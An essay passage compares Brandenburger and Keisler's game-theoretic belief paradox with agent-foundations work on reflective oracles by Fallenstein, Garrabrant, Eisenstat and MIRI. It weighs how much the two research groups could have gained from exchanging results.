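On one reading, the two groups missed a useful exchange. They used the same weak condition without consulting each other, and both knew of the 1984 paper. Their motives were also more alike than their reference lists suggest, since both were trying to remove a privileged position outside the game. Brandenburger and Keisler considered players who can use the theorist's own tools, and Fallenstein and colleagues made players an ordinary part of the world.

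On the other reading, the two groups had little to exchange. The paradox depends on negation, which the safety researchers had deliberately given up by letting agents choose probabilities. None of the results above would have answered Garrabrant's topological question, and game theorists could not have used an answer to it to decide which beliefs a model should contain. Eisenstat needed reflective oracles, which his own colleagues had already invented.

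The second reading fits the main results better. Neither group seems to have needed the other's theorems to prove its own, and sharing them would mostly have saved a few weeks of work and some terminology. The exception is work on agents that have definite beliefs about other agents and reason about them in logic, such as MIRI's earlier work on programs that cooperate when they can prove things about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler's 2006 paper proves that two such agents can't each assume every nonempty predicate about the other that their common first-order language can express, which would have been useful to anyone who hoped they could.
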